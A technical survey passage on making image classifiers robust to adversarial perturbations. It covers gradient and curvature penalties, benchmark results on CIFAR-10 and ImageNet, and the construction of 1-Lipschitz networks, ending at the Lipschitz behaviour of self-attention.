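A small loss gradient doesn't always mean a small slope. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, a margin m with slope s produces a loss gradient of size s/(1 + e^m). A margin of 2 with a slope of 1 gives 0.12, while a margin of 10 with a slope of 10 gives about 0.0005, which is about 260 times smaller. Yet if the margin falls linearly, the boundary is 2 away in the first case and 1 away in the second. Training can therefore lower the penalty on correctly classified inputs by scaling up the scores, without moving the boundary. This is one way gradient masking can arise. On misclassified inputs, m is negative and scaling up the scores makes the loss gradient larger, so the penalty works best while the network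 still gets some training examples wrong.

The alternative is to penalise the scores directly. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every input feature, with one row per class, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, added this norm to the loss in a second phase of training, after the network had already learned its task. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. On CIFAR-10, the average change that DeepFool needed, as a share of the image's own L2 norm, was

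- 1.2% for an undefended network
- 1.4% with a penalty on the loss gradient
- 2.1% with Hein and Andriushchenko's penalty on the differences between the gradients of each pair of scores
- 3.4% with the Jacobian penalty.

Clean accuracy stayed close to 89% throughout. The order reversed on handwritten digits when the attack altered one pixel at a time, with the loss-gradient penalty doing better than the Jacobian penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to the Jacobian penalty's Frobenius norm, which suits L2 changes, whereas the attack concentrated its changes on a few pixels. All three of their attacks are weak by later standards. The ranking is evidence that penalising the gradients of the scores can help, but the gains may be smaller under a stronger attack.

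The exact Jacobian penalty needs a backward pass for every class, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) instead estimates the penalty at each step by drawing a random direction v of length 1 in the space of scores and computing the gradient of v·F(x). The squared length of that gradient, multiplied by the number of classes, equals the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm on average. For example, a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has a squared norm of 10. The estimate is 18 if v points along the first score, 2 if it points along the second, and 10 on average over all directions.

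One sample per image gives a noisy estimate, but the errors largely cancel over a batch. On handwritten digits, *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* found almost no difference between one sample and the exact calculation, and the penalty lowered the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 while accuracy stayed at about 99%. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) also found that using a random projection did not reduce accuracy, and that penalising the scores worked somewhat better than penalising the probabilities computed from them. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a version that draws the random direction in input space instead of output space and measures how far the scores move, which takes a forward pass.

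### Early results against attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the squared L2 penalty on small networks for handwritten digits, house numbers and letters. Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Penalised networks resisted images made to fool other networks, and resisted them better than adversarially trained networks did when ε was large. They still seemed vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients.

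In a pilot study, Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people what the altered images looked like. For handwritten digits, participants saw the attacker's target digit in 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalised network and 2.0% of those that fooled an undefended network. Some of the successful attacks had therefore turned one digit into another, so the classifier was not wrong to change its answer. The study was small, and the paper's attacks were too weak to show how robust the networks were.

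Finlay and Oberman ran a harder test in 2019. For each of 1,000 images they applied four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful change. These were the results on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity perturbations, with a squared L1 penalty and λ = 1:

| Training | Error without attack | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
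| Gradient penalty | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

Training with the penalty took less than half as long as adversarial training and performed nearly as well against the small perturbation. The paper reports a gap of about five percentage points there, but the gap was nearly 13 points at 8/255. This is consistent with the penalty's reliance on a linear estimate of the loss, which is most reliable close to the input.

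### Smooth activations and the ImageNet result

For several years, gradient penalties took less compute than adversarial training but worked less well, and nobody had made them competitive on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) did so in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, using almost the same penalty. They first measured the L1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. It averaged 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, a newer design called a vision transformer, the averages were 3,892 and 37.

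In the robust ResNet-50, the average gradient was 12 on images that survived a ten-step attack and 87 on images that did not. In the standard ResNet-50, only 0.25% of images survived the same attack, and their average gradient was 0.03. AutoAttack, a standard suite of stronger attacks, then reduced the standard network's accuracy to zero, so even these tiny gradients offered no protection, as one would expect if they came from very confident predictions and not from a gentle slope.

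Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained Swin-B to minimise

0.8 × ℓ(x) + 1.2 × (ε/0.225) × ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The division by 0.225 converts ε to the network's own units, because the software divides pixel values by their standard deviation before the network receives them. Training started from a network that had already learned ImageNet and continued for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on unperturbed images only. The comparison was with adversarial training that used three attack steps per image.

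| Swin-B on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

Against perturbations of 4/255, the penalised network reached 92% of adversarial training's accuracy with about 63% of the computation. The accuracy gap nearly disappeared at 1/255 and grew above 4/255, but stayed below ten points. Adversarial training might have done better at 1/255 if it had also trained at that size. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered the penalised network's accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the result probably doesn't depend on the attack stopping too early.

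Adversarial training with one attack step also relies on a single input gradient and takes even less computation, but in the same setting it failed against an attack with more steps. After 57 epochs, the network correctly classified 52% of images under the one-step attack used in training, but fewer than 10% under a 100-step attack. The penalised network didn't fail in this way.

The main change since the earlier attempts was the activation function, the simple non-linear function that a network applies between layers. Older networks mostly use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Swin-B uses GeLU, a similar function with a rounded corner. To isolate the effect of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took one ResNet-50, swapped its activations, briefly retrained each version and then applied each defence for 50 epochs.

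| ResNet-50 activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU (also smooth) | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

The smooth functions improved the results of adversarial training by only one or two points, but a network trained with the penalty was useful only if it had them.

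### Why ReLU defeats the penalty

The penalty can miss a steep slope near a training example, and it cannot train a ReLU unit to move its corner. Suppose a unit's output is 5 × max(0, x − b), so the slope is 0 when x is below the corner at b and 5 when x is above it. At x = 1 with b = 1.01, the input gradient and the penalty are both zero, although the steep slope begins only 0.01 away. At x = 1 with b = 0.99, the gradient is 5. Raising b by slightly more than 0.01 would reduce the gradient to zero, but the derivative of the gradient with respect to b is zero, so the penalty can reduce the factor of 5 but does not move b. If other parts of the loss move the corner past a training example, the penalty jumps.

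Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues make the more formal argument that gradient descent on the penalty relies on the input gradient changing smoothly with the weights, which doesn't happen in a ReLU network. With GeLU or SiLU, the slope rises gradually from about 0 to about 1, so its derivative indicates which way to move b.

Adversarial training avoids the problem because it lowers the loss at a perturbed input and never differentiates the gradient. The finite-difference shortcut also uses losses at two points, so a corner between them can affect the penalty. That may be why Finlay and Oberman made some progress with ReLU networks, although they also used smaller images.

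### Optimiser, strength and the place of these results

Even a smooth network can fail if the training steps are too large, because the gradient norm changes drastically in the first epochs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that accuracy crashed with a high learning rate, or with an optimiser that doesn't adapt its step size to each weight. They used AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, and halved the peak learning rate of the adversarial-training recipe to 0.000625. Over the first five epochs, the learning rate rose from 0.00001 and the weight on the penalty rose from zero.

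They then tested a stronger penalty by retraining the finished Swin-B for 30 epochs. Raising the weight on the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4, and lowering the weight on the ordinary loss to 0.6, increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.6% to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that when λ is far too large, accuracy is the same with and without an attack, because the network's scores hardly depend on the input and it can no longer classify. They chose the λ with the highest accuracy on attacked validation images among the settings that were still at least 97% as accurate on normal ones.

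On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 2024 recipe reached 39.6% under AutoAttack with a small network, against 42.1% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was eight points higher. Both robust accuracies are low by current standards. Models from 2019 to 2022 ranked around 34th on RobustBench, a public comparison of robust classifiers, reached about 60%, mostly with larger networks and in some cases with extra training images. On ImageNet, the strongest model that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues listed in 2024 was an adversarially trained Swin-L, a larger relative of Swin-B, with 59.6% at 4/255. The penalty therefore comes close to adversarial training on the same network with less computation, though it doesn't hold the record for robust accuracy.

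### Aligning the gradient with edges

Robust networks are also most sensitive along the outlines of objects, whereas ordinary networks are most sensitive in flat regions such as plain backgrounds. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the size of the gradient at a pixel and the strength of the image's edges there, both on a logarithmic scale. It was −0.45 in the ordinary Swin-B and +0.56 in both robust networks.

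To find out whether this pattern causes robustness or is only a by-product, they trained a network to point its gradient towards the edges. The training loss rewarded cosine similarity between the gradient of a likely class's score and an edge map of the image. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the loss did not explicitly limit the gradient's size. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved, with a clean accuracy of 76.8%.

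That is a surprisingly large effect for a method that uses no perturbed images and does not penalise the gradient's size, and it suggests that the gradient's pattern contributes to robustness. It is not proof, because training for direction may also have reduced the size. The result also depends heavily on what is aligned. When the gradient of the loss was aligned, the network failed to train at all. When only the absolute values of the gradient were aligned, the network learned gradients that followed the edges but flipped sign from pixel to pixel, and it was not robust.

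### Penalising curvature

A small gradient at the input is of limited use if it grows a short distance away. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, extend Hein and Andriushchenko's local certificate to include this growth explicitly. Let g be the size of the margin's gradient at the input and K the largest curvature of the margin within a distance R, where curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. The prediction cannot change within R as long as

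margin > R × (g + R × K/2).

With a margin of 2, g = 1 and K = 2, this condition is the same as in the earlier example of a local bound, where removing the gradient entirely raised the radius only from 1 to 1.41. Reducing the curvature to a quarter of its value instead would raise the radius to 1.46. Once the gradient is fairly small, reducing the curvature can increase the radius more than reducing the gradient further.

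The ImageNet experiment supports the same conclusion. The Swin-B trained with the gradient penalty and the one trained adversarially had almost the same average gradient and curvature at the original images, but both rose faster along the direction of an attack in the penalised network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this network may have overfitted to the clean images, becoming smooth at the points where training measured its gradient. This could account for much of the remaining gap to adversarial training.

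Three kinds of penalty address curvature:

- **Curvature regularisation** computes the input gradient at the image and again a short step away, and penalises the difference.
- **Local linearity penalties** compare losses. One version perturbs an image in two random ways, takes a point on the line between the two copies, and penalises the squared gap between the loss there and the value that a straight line would predict. A steep straight slope incurs no penalty, so the method still needs something else to limit the slope.
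- **Hessian penalties** limit the largest curvature in any direction. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives with respect to the input.

A full Hessian for one CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries. Mustafa and colleagues avoid computing it in full. They start from a random direction and adjust it over ten steps towards the direction of greatest curvature. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian with one direction, which takes about as much computation as ordinary backpropagation. They then penalise the curvature in that direction together with the gradient. The ten steps must run for every rival class, so the method loses much of the speed advantage of gradient penalties. It also requires smooth activations, since a ReLU network's scores have zero curvature everywhere except at the corners.

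Mustafa and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, their penalty matched a gradient-only penalty for moderate perturbations and beat it for large ones. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, their penalty also beat the gradient-only penalty, but adversarial training did better up to a perturbation size of 4. They used a strong attack with 50 steps and ten random starts, so the ordering is credible for these small images, but it is little evidence of how the methods would compare on photographs.

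Research on "flat" networks often means low curvature with respect to the weights, which is different from a small input gradient. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites findings that flatness in the weights is associated with better accuracy under attack. But according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), it is theoretically unclear how limits on parameter gradients carry over to input gradients, so the input gradient still needs to be measured directly.

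*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) penalises how quickly derivatives with respect to the input grow from one order to the next. On a two-dimensional toy problem and on handwritten digits, this penalty gave flatter scores than a leading method for flattening the loss in the weights, at similar accuracy.

### Two recent alternatives

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, apply the idea of alignment at several layers. At each chosen layer, they train the gradient of the loss to point in the same direction as that layer's features or, at the input, the image itself. A perturbation at right angles to the image then leaves the loss unchanged, to a first approximation. But alignment doesn't make the gradient smaller, which weakens the argument. In L2, the worst first-order rise in the loss is still ε times the gradient's size, and an attacker can cause it by perturbing the image along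 its own direction. Lin and colleagues reply that such a perturbation mostly rescales features that are already present, which networks tolerate well.

Their tests on CIFAR-10 are inconclusive. Under APGD, a strong gradient attack, the aligned network kept 57.8% accuracy and an adversarially trained one 42.5%. Under the targeted version, which aims at specific wrong classes, the aligned network did worse, with 19.4% against 28.0%. Such a large drop between two versions of one attack is a typical sign of gradient masking. An attacker can choose the method, so the lowest score matters most. Over all the attacks in the comparison, it was 19.4% for the aligned network and 21.6% for the adversarially trained one.

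The AutoAttack scores are not usable, because they give the undefended network 86% accuracy although targeted APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, reduced the same network's accuracy to zero. The alignment also generalised poorly, falling from about 0.94 on training images to about 0.54 on test images. Lin and colleagues have therefore not shown an improvement over adversarial training.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, try to avoid input derivatives altogether. For each layer of a ReLU network, they take the difference between the values before and after the activation and pass it through the remaining layers with the activations left out, which gives a direction in the space of scores. The penalty is the loss after shifting the scores along these directions while requiring the same prediction. It needs only extra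 forward calculations, and training with it took less computation than adversarial training with three attack steps.

On handwritten digits, the method matched three-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 2% of the image's L2 norm, and fell behind for larger ones. Any defence has little to add at 2%, because even at 7.5% AutoAttack only reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 99.5% to 88.4%. There is better evidence that the directions themselves matter. At a perturbation size of 10%, the attack fooled the undefended network on 28.0% of images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay along the matching input directions cut this to 9.2%, whereas removing the same number of random directions only cut it to 25.4%.

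### Settings and signs of trouble

For someone training a network with a gradient penalty today, the published experiments support the following settings.

| Choice | Reasonable setting | Symptom of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L1 of the gradient against L-infinity changes, L2 against L2 changes | The network resists one kind of perturbation and fails against another |
| λ | Near ε in the network's own input units (unsquared penalty), rising from zero over the first epochs | Too small: attacks still succeed almost everywhere. Too large: accuracy with and without an attack becomes equal, and low |
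| Activation | GeLU or SiLU | With ReLU, clean accuracy collapses and accuracy under attack barely rises |
| Optimiser | AdamW with a low learning rate and a warm-up | Accuracy crashes early in training, even with smooth activations |

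## Building networks whose slope cannot exceed a set value

A network built entirely from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs has a slope of at most 1 everywhere, including at inputs unlike anything in the training data. A gradient penalty, by contrast, lowers the slope at the training inputs. Setting the limit at 1 does not restrict which decisions the network can make, because rescaling all the scores changes the slope without changing the decisions. It is hard to find layers that meet this limit and still let the network classify well.

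### The product rule and why it is loose

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on their combined constant, a rule that Szegedy and colleagues applied to AlexNet. For example, a layer with constant 3 followed by one with constant 2 has a combined constant of at most 6. In L2, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. ReLU and most other common activations have a constant of at most 1, sometimes after slight rescaling, so they don't increase the product.

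For ordinary networks the product can be far too large. Take a layer B that multiplies the first of two coordinates by 0.1 and the second by 10, followed by a layer A that does the opposite:

B = (0.1, 0; 0, 10) and A = (10, 0; 0, 0.1),

where a semicolon separates the rows. Both have a spectral norm of 10, so the product rule gives 100. But AB is the identity matrix, which has a norm of 1. B stretches the second coordinate, and A then shrinks it again. A certified radius based on the product would be a hundred times too small. This kind of mismatch between layers can account for the factor of 40 in the small classifier that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured.

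The product rule is exact for a chain of orthogonal matrices. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where Qᵀ is the transpose and I the identity. It rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the slope of the chain and the product of the individual slopes are both 1.

Capping only the largest singular value at 1 also keeps the bound valid, but the network may then be much flatter than the bound allows. Suppose each of ten layers has singular values 1 and 0.5, and every layer scales the direction that separates two classes by 0.5. The difference between the classes, and therefore the margin, shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, while the certificate is still calculated with a slope of 1. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if a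 network with a single output has weight matrices of norm at most 1 and a gradient of size 1 almost everywhere, one can replace every weight matrix with one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function the network computes.

### A penalty towards orthogonality

Brau and colleagues sort the constructions by where they impose the constraint, which can be in the loss, in the network or in the optimiser. Parseval networks, which date from 2017, put it in the loss. For each weight matrix W, training adds the penalty

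(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where ‖ ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero only when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. With a suitable step size, one step of gradient descent on it is

W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each step of this correction changes every singular value s of W to 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999, so a few steps would be enough if nothing else changed the weights. But training also updates W to reduce the classification loss, which can make W less orthogonal, and running the correction to the end after every update takes too much computation. The weights therefore stay close to orthogonal without reaching it. If the spectral norm is 1.01 in each of 32 layers, the product is 1.37, and a certificate calculated with a product of 1 would be wrong.

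Anil and colleagues make the same iteration, known as Björck orthonormalisation, part of the network. Each forward pass applies two or three iterations to the stored weights and uses the result, and training differentiates through these iterations. At the end of training, they apply 15 or more iterations so that the finished network closely satisfies the limit.

### Maps from free parameters to admissible weights

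In many methods, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the weight matrix that the layer applies. The weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 for any θ, so training can use any loss and any optimiser. The formula adds computation to every training step, but for a dense layer, where every output depends on every input, one can compute the final weights once and store them.

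Here are four of these maps applied to θ = (2, 1; 0, 1), where A = θ − θᵀ = (0, 1; −1, 0).

| Map | Formula | Resulting weights | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ / ‖θ‖ | (0.87, 0.44; 0, 0.44) | 1 and 0.38 |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | (0.82, 0.50; 0, 0.50) | 1 and 0.41 |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | (0, −1; 1, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| Matrix exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | (0.54, 0.84; −0.84, 0.54) | 1 and 1 |

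Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its largest singular value. Software usually estimates this value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. Stopping early gives too small an estimate, so the layer's slope can exceed the limit and make a certificate invalid. The division also shrinks the smaller singular values, so the layer's slope can be well below the limit in other directions.

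Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced the almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of the absolute values of θᵀθ. In the example, θᵀθ = (4, 2; 2, 2), so the row sums are 6 and 4, and the map divides the first column of θ by √6 and the second by 2. If the columns of θ are already perpendicular, D contains only their squared lengths, and dividing by the lengths gives orthogonal weights. The more the columns overlap, the more the rescaling shrinks them. Training for large margins therefore favours columns with little overlap, and Prach and Lampert found that the learned matrices end up close to orthogonal.

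The Cayley map gives an exactly orthogonal matrix. In the example, I − A = (1, −1; 1, 1) and the inverse of I + A is half of that matrix, so their product is (0, −1; 1, 0), a quarter turn. Its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The matrix exponential of the same A is a rotation by one radian. Both maps give orthogonal matrices because A is skew-symmetric, meaning that it changes sign when transposed. Neither map depends on the part of θ that stays the same when transposed.

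A newer map, the block reflector (BRO), is I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which reverses every direction in the span of θ's columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If θ is the single column (1, 1), the map is the reflection (0, −1; −1, 0). θ must have fewer columns than rows, because a square invertible θ would always give −I and leave nothing to learn.

### Residual layers

Most modern networks use residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it. The obvious bound on the slope of x + g(x) is 1 plus the slope of g, so even a correction with slope 1 can double the bound at every layer. The convex potential layer (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), avoids this by subtracting a correction of a special form:

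x − (2/‖W‖²) × Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The derivative of the layer at any input is I − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀSW, where S is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that ReLU switches on at that input and a 0 for each unit it switches off. The matrix WᵀSW scales each direction in a set of perpendicular directions by a factor between 0 and ‖W‖². The derivative therefore scales each of them by a factor between −1 and 1, so it lengthens no vector. For example, with one input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 max(0, x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x.

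*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) aimed to give a common derivation of spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers, CPL and AOL. Its own layer, SLL, has the form of CPL but replaces the spectral norm with AOL's row sums, so it needs no power iteration.

### Why convolutions are harder

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which compute each output pixel from a small neighbourhood of input pixels, using the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. Each pixel has a list of values called channels. A convolution is a linear map on the whole image, and making the kernel orthogonal as a matrix does not make that map orthogonal.

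One way to bound the slope of a convolution is to work with frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform, which preserves lengths when suitably scaled, splits a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all these matrices have a norm of at most 1, so applying the Cayley map or the block reflector to each matrix can enforce the bound. But the resulting kernel is usually as large as the image. In practice the network multiplies in frequency space, so every layer needs a transform and an inverse transform, even after training.

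AOL and spectral normalisation modify the kernel directly, producing an ordinary convolution that can be stored. SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) uses the matrix exponential and recomputes its series for every input, so it still requires extra computation after training.

### Optimising on the orthogonal matrices

The maps above put extra computation inside the network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, moved it into the optimiser. Their weight matrices start out orthogonal, and every update is a small rotation, so they remain orthogonal. For a weight matrix X with ordinary gradient G, the update works as follows:

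1. Remove the part of the gradient that would take X off the set of orthogonal matrices, leaving G − X sym(XᵀG), where sym averages a matrix with its transpose.
2. Multiply by Xᵀ and by minus the learning rate to get a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ.
3. Replace X with X exp(Δ).

If X = I and G = (1, 2; 0, 1), the first step leaves (0, 1; −1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.01, the update turns X by 0.01 radians. Subtracting 0.01 × G directly would have changed the lengths as well. (The actual optimiser also uses running averages of the gradient, as Adam does.)

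Computing a matrix exponential at each update would normally take too long, but Δ is small because large networks train with small learning rates. Hu and colleagues therefore use only I + Δ + Δ²/2 when the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, add one or two more terms for norms up to 1, and compute the full exponential beyond that. The three-term version lengthens a vector by about one part in a billion for the turn of 0.01 radians, but would lengthen it by 12% for a turn of one radian. SOC cannot use this shortcut because its exponential must produce the whole weight matrix, not just a small change to it.

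The small errors still accumulate, so once per epoch the optimiser computes the singular values of each matrix and resets them to 1. A second safeguard adapts Lookahead, a standard technique that periodically averages the current weights with earlier ones. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector by 29%. Hu and colleagues therefore return to the earlier matrix and apply half of the rotation accumulated since then. Omitting either safeguard lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

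This update works for square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. To let neighbouring pixels interact, it shifts some of the channels by one pixel. A LipNeXt block

- adds a learned number for each pixel position
- mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix R
- shifts a sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of the four directions, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite one
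- undoes R
- applies a second orthogonal matrix, a bias and an activation.

None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs. Each layer lets information travel one pixel further, much as in a stack of small convolutions.

Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately. With wrap-around edges, such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The theorem requires the kernel to be small compared with the image, although they state it for kernels of any size. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves every length. Kernels used in practice are usually small enough for the conclusion to hold.

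Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.2% with no channels shifted, 85.0% with a quarter shifted and 79.0% with all shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel makes the network lose information about where features were.

### Why ReLU wastes slope

The activations between the layers can also flatten the network. ReLU has a slope of zero wherever its input is negative, so part of the gradient disappears there as it passes back through the layers during training.

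The absolute value |x| is a simple test, since its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. An unrestricted network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the weights of the two layers, (1, −1) and (1, 1), each have a norm of √2. Dividing both by √2 to reduce their norms to 1 gives only |x|/2, which would halve any certified radius. Anil and colleagues proved that adding layers or units cannot fix this. If a network has weight matrices of norm at most 1 and activations that act on each unit separately, never decrease and have a slope of at most 1, then it can have a gradient of size 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. In their experiments, constrained ReLU networks kept most units positive, which preserved the gradient but made the networks nearly linear.

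The GroupSort activation divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so the gradient keeps its size. With groups of two, each pair becomes its maximum and its minimum, and the activation is called MaxMin or MinMax. To compute |x| exactly, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin turns these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the output layer applies weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2. Networks that sort all of a layer's units at once are no more expressive than networks that sort pairs, and they are often harder to train.

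LipNeXt uses β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5, it is equivalent to MinMax between two rotations. Hu and colleagues chose 0.75, which did slightly better. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes a zigzag-shaped activation instead and reports that fitting the training data is generally harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalising from it. This difficulty, the opposite of the usual concern with neural networks, helps explain why so much of this research is about expressive power.

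### What these networks can approximate

No 1-Lipschitz network can follow a function that is steeper than 1. It is less obvious whether such networks can approximate every function that does obey the limit. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with norm-limited weights can, using a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximation. On a closed and bounded region, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function as closely as one likes if it meets two conditions:

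- The maximum and the minimum of any two functions in the family also belong to it.
- For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the family takes those values there.

GroupSort computes the maximum and minimum directly. But Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses L-infinity distances and doesn't carry over easily to L2, which most certificates use. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) uses L2 for the input, but its norm on the weights limits each row separately instead of limiting the spectral norm, so networks with orthogonal layers need their own proof.

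Residual networks can do the same with ReLU. The CPL layer with W = (−1, 1)/√2 and b = 0 replaces a pair of values with their maximum and minimum, so MaxMin is a special case of a residual ReLU layer. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) uses this to prove two theorems for L2. The first covers networks of any width and depth built from CPL-type layers. It leaves the network's first linear layer unrestricted and requires only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz. Real CPL networks limit the norm of that layer too, and Murari and colleagues state that their theory does not cover such networks. Brau and colleagues nonetheless cite the theorem as evidence that the residual term is enough to make CPL and SLL networks fully expressive.

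The second theorem limits every layer explicitly and needs only three more units per layer than the input has features. It relies on being able to write any continuous function made of flat pieces as a maximum of minimums of linear functions. The network carries a copy of the input through all its layers, computes one linear function at a time, and updates a running minimum and a running maximum. This requires extra linear layers between the residual ones, and the theorem does not limit how many layers the network may need.

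Both theorems concern networks with one output, which is enough to separate two classes. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove only that approximating networks exist, without guaranteeing that those networks are 1-Lipschitz. So the theory does not yet cover classifiers with many classes. It also does not show that training would find a good approximation.

### Why standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

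Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image classifiers, treat their input as a list of tokens, each a vector representing a piece of text or a patch of an image. An attention layer multiplies every token by a matrix, then replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. The weight on each token depends on its dot product with the token being updated, called the query. A softmax function converts the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1 by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

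Suppose a dot-product self-attention layer receives three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, t and −t, and all the layer's matrices equal 1. The first token's dot products are all zero, so the three weights are equal and the output for that token is 0. If the first token rises by a small amount h, the weight on t grows, the weight on −t shrinks, and the output rises by about h × (1 + 2t²)/3. The slope is 67 when t = 10 and 6,667 when t = 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant exists. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for dot-product attention in general. The slope is unbounded because a token's value affects both the weights and the vectors they average. The softmax alone has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, as *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows.

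If the tokens stay within a bounded region, the constant is finite but may be large. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved that it then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, so cutting an image into four times as many patches can double the constant. For very long inputs, they found a different bound that doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Transformers usually keep their tokens bounded with layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard spread, but its own slope is unbounded when a token's values are nearly equal.

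### Attention with a bounded slope

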